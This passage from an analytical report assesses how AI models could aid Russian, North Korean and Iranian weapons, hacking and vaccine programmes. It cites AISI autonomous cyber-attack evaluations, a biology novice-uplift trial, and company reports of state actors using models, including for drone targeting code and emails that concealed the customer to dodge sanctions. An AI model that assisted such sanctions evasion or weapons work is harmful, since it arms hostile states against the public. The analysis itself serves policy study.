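The public evidence of theft and analysis is much better here than for most Russian hacking. Anthropic says the group used AI at every point in its operations, but does not say how much of the reverse engineering Claude did or report that any Russian drone maker received the results.

A model can supply only information that is in the stolen document or in the text it was trained on. The circuit diagram for the TEA laser did not show where to put the capacitor, so a model given only the diagram could not have supplied the answer. A model trained on later accounts of the laser, including Collins's, might have given the builder that information at once. Manuals and online forums contain many such tips for common techniques. Far less has been published about making a stealth coating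 or sealing a missile's fuel tank, because governments forbid the few people who know how from publishing it.

The engineer also has to notice when an answer is wrong. A model may explain a planted false file as fluently as a genuine one. He therefore still needs some expertise of his own unless he can test the answer easily, and testing is easiest in software.

### When the product is software

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures their hacking ability on simulated computer networks. One simulation is a 32-step attack on a company, from exploring its network to taking complete control, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had just announced, was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3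 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The earlier version had finished in 3 of 10, as did OpenAI's GPT-5.5. With so few attempts, chance alone would produce a gap this large between two equally good versions more than a third of the time. But the newer version probably was better, because it also finished 3 of 10 attempts at a second simulation, which involves industrial control systems and which no model had completed before.

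A hacker needs very little industrial capacity to use a model's output, which is commands and code that run mostly on the victim's machines. The result of each command comes back quickly, so the model can soon try something else if it makes a mistake. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. If a model needed as little computing power to run as DeepSeek's, about 120 accelerators could process enough tokens for 500 attempts of that size a day.

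AISI's simulations are easier than a real attack. The model started with access to the network, which a real hacker has to gain first. The network had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. In a real company, a defender who noticed the fifth step could disconnect the machine and prevent the remaining 27. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, and said it could not tell how the model would perform against good defenses. However, the tests may understate the model's ability, because its results were still improving when it reached the token limit.

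Russia and North Korea already have skilled hackers, so a stolen model would mainly let them attack more targets at once. They could then steal more research, but would be no better at building anything from it. North Korea's hackers could also steal more money, which its missile factories can spend on parts.

A model can also help write the software inside a weapon. Anthropic describes a Russian team that used Claude to develop software for attack drones, including code that steers a drone to its target using the drone's own camera. The team had moved beyond design and tested the code on real circuit boards. The project began in mid-May 2026 and lasted at most three and a half months, since Anthropic's account covers activity it disrupted by August.

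Anthropic judged that the team was a small group of freelancers rather than a state body, and that it had ties to a regional university. The members claimed to have money from the defense ministry and two other Russian funding programs, but Anthropic could not verify this. They were already specialists, so the case does not show that a model can turn amateurs into weapons designers. Nobody has reported how the software performs in combat, but if it works, Russia has factories that can copy it onto every drone at almost no cost.

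A model could also give Iranian users of PRODAS, the stolen program for designing artillery shells, some of the support that the software's maker sold to legitimate customers, such as a warning that a result makes no sense.

### When the work is in a laboratory

The best evidence on laboratory skill comes from a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that scientists use to carry genes. Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked without a teacher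 in a fully equipped laboratory, and the judges did not know who had used AI.

Only 4 of the 77 AI users (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the other 76 participants (6.6 percent). Across all 153 participants, the two groups did not differ significantly on any single task either. The AI users came closest to a clear advantage in growing cells, where 68.8 percent of them succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They also tended to get further before failing. On 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, the AI users had a higher completion rate.

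So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be anything from a moderate reduction in the chance of success to more than a doubling.

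The models did worst where participants most needed an expert. One task required working with DNA sequences and choosing the right materials, and the models frequently got both wrong. Beginners may not know enough to spot such errors or to ask a better question. Over the weeks, the AI users found the models less helpful, and both groups rated YouTube above any single model. A video shows how an experienced person does the work and what a healthy culture looks like, which is closer to Collins's laboratory visits than written advice is.

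One result of the trial also weakens the case for stressing tacit knowledge. More than half of the participants who had only the internet learned to grow cells without a teacher. Hong and colleagues had expected this task to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor.

Beginners gained far more from AI on biology tasks that they could do entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners with AI beat those without it on seven of eight sets of tests, and beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models often scored even higher working alone. The two studies used different people and tasks, so they can't be compared exactly, but together they suggest that a user's inexperience matters little if a model can do the whole job, and much more if somebody has to do the work by hand.

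A state would not staff a vaccine or weapons program with beginners. A trained virologist can ask precise questions, recognize a bad answer and carry out a good one. Hong and colleagues think this may explain why AI has sped up the work of trained researchers in other studies. But a virologist also needs less help. Scientists at Gamaleya in Russia and Razi in Iran had grown cells for years before the pandemic. Russia instead struggled to produce the second dose of Sputnik V reliably in large amounts, a task Hong's trial did not test.

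The participants also had to learn alone in eight weeks, while a state can pay a team for years. But Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, two of the things North Korea's vaccine developers found hardest to get, so the trial leaves out much of the problem a poor state would face.

The models in the trial are also more than a year old, and nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. Anthropic says its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user do dangerous biological research, but that it can no longer be sure of this for its newest models. Its examples are of working scientists in unnamed countries who used Claude through resellers despite Anthropic's regional restrictions. In one case, the model drafted a complete research funding application in about an hour. That could save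 a scientist days of desk work, but it does not show that the scientist's experiments went faster.

### When factories, materials or test sites are missing

Good advice can show engineers that they need less than they thought, as when banister rail turned out to be good enough for the electrodes of a TEA laser. A model that could identify which tolerances matter might spare them the search for a better machine tool. It might also suggest a substitute for a material they cannot import, or a process that suits the machines they already have.

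Often, though, a program lacks equipment or parts that a model can't supply. No explanation would have made Soviet milling machines accurate enough to copy America's quiet submarine propellers. In Libya, a model might have helped the few engineers unpack and set up more of the centrifuge equipment, but it could not have made the thousands of missing parts.

Physical processes also take time, however good the advice. Suppose a vaccine factory makes one batch at a time and takes a month and a half over each, as R-Pharm did. If a model helped it get the process right on the fourth batch instead of the sixth, the factory would save three months, but the four batches would still take six months.

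If the factory is on the critical path, the program would not finish sooner even if a model produced the design in a day. The model would help more by catching a mistake in the factory's plans before construction began.

A model can do the paperwork involved in equipping a factory. Anthropic describes a purchasing manager at a Moscow design bureau who used Claude to look for foreign goods with both civilian and military uses, including German magnetometers and several thousand wafers for solar cells used in space. Claude found intermediaries in China and Hong Kong, compared prices and drafted emails that hid who the customer was. Anthropic believes the goods were likely for Russian government and defense-industry customers, but could not confirm this for every order.

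Much of this was clerical work, done faster. It could matter more to a sanctioned arms industry than advice from a brilliant engineer, since Russia's arms makers still depend on foreign chips and tools. But it helps only while someone is willing to sell, and a model cannot ensure that the supplier delivers.

A lack of test data also limits what a stolen model can do. The model could help engineers work out why a missile broke up if they have measurements from the flight. North Korea can get those from its own launches. A program with nowhere to test has no such data, and a simulation based on guesses about the hardware can give precise but wrong results.

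Advice therefore helps most when a program has the people and machines but lacks one piece of knowledge. North Korea's missile engineers might be in that position if their fuel tanks keep corroding, although the answer may be too secret for any model to have learned. Iran's vaccine institutes have working factories and could use a model to learn about mRNA, but they would still need new equipment. A model would help North Korea's vaccine plants least. They could not replace missing imports even of vaccines whose methods are widely published, so a lack of explanations is very unlikely to have been their main problem.

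### What users in the three states have asked for

So far, the AI companies' reports mostly describe hackers from the three states using AI to research targets, write messages and fix code. According to the trade publication SC Media, Google found in January 2025 that Iranian groups used its Gemini models the most among the state-backed hackers it had identified, while Russian groups made limited use of them. The Iranian groups asked about subjects including defense organizations, experts and weapons. Iran International's *Google says Iran-backed hackers use its Gemini AI for research* quotes Google's judgment that AI let such groups "move faster and at higher volume" rather than do anything disruptively new.

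The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that an Iranian group, APT42, used Gemini to translate, to invent believable reasons for contacting its targets and to find errors in its code. A North Korean group that poses as corporate recruiters looked up technical jobs and salaries at major defense companies. Lazarus also used fake job offers to approach European drone makers, so better offers could bring North Korea more stolen designs.

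North Koreans probably also use AI to get real jobs. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes accounts that prepared fraudulent applications for remote work, similar to North Korea's known schemes to place IT workers abroad. OpenAI could not determine where the users were. It separately banned Korean-language accounts that had sought help with malware. Their behavior was consistent with that of North Korean hackers, but OpenAI could not confirm who the users were.

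Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes the most systematic North Korean use of AI. APT45, also known as the military hacking group Andariel, sent AI thousands of repetitive requests to analyze known software flaws and check whether code for exploiting them worked. Google thinks the group could not practically have managed this volume without AI. Western agencies say Andariel steals research for North Korea's weapons programs, so AI was speeding up the theft here, with no sign that it helped anyone use what was stolen.

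Russian use of AI seems to have grown or become easier to see. The same Google report describes malware aimed at Ukrainian organizations that contained AI-written filler, apparently to disguise its purpose. One program, for example, checked the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Russian content farm that used ChatGPT. These uses are modest compared with those of the espionage group that Anthropic caught, which used AI for tasks ranging from choosing targets to organizing the stolen files.

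Google and Anthropic differ on how much AI has helped hackers. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group had not seen state-backed hackers gain "breakthrough capabilities." In September, Anthropic wrote that AI had collapsed the gap in labor and tools between state operations and individuals. Models improved between the two reports, which may explain part of the difference. Both companies also sell AI and choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says its cases are notable rather than typical.

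These reports are a poor guide to whether AI is helping weapons engineers. Hackers use foreign accounts and leave traces that security teams know how to find, while an engineer asking about metal fatigue looks like any other customer. Google saw no direct attacks on leading AI models by the state groups it tracked in 2025, so the known cases involve ordinary access, which AI companies can monitor and cut off. They couldn't monitor a model that a ministry ran on its own computers. Anthropic learned that one military researcher in China had such a model only because he was also using Claude to build software that he connected to the model.
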